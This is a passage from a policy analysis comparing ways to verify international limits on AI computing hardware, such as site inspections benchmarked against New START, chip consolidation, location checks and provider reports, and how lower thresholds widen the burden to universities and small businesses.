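Inspections need the most people. The New START nuclear treaty between the United States and Russia allowed 18 inspections a year. At that rate, visiting every data centre above 10 MW would take between 19 and 74 years, based on a 2023 estimate of 335 to 1,325 sites. An inspectorate could make more visits and skip buildings without AI chips, but it would need far more staff than New START did, especially if it stationed inspectors or installed cameras at each site.

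Moving chips into fewer buildings would reduce that cost and the number of governments whose cooperation the system needs. Scher and Thiergart point out that people could still own the chips and use them remotely, as cloud customers do now. The burden would fall on owners who had to move their equipment and on countries that lost data centres.

Location checks and provider reports need fewer new staff than site inspections because software can do much of the checking and providers already keep billing records. A chip registry affects every buyer of AI chips, most of whom have nothing to hide. Provider reports affect companies that rent chips, which would give those companies a reason to buy instead unless another rule covered developers' own campuses.

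Lower thresholds increase the burden under every method. Baker and colleagues limit their system to thousands of chips used for months, partly to avoid intruding on smaller users. Scher and Thiergart warn that covering consumer hardware could infringe on privacy. A system aimed at a few dozen campuses mostly affects large companies, while one that had to account for every group of 16 H100s would also affect universities, hospitals and small businesses.
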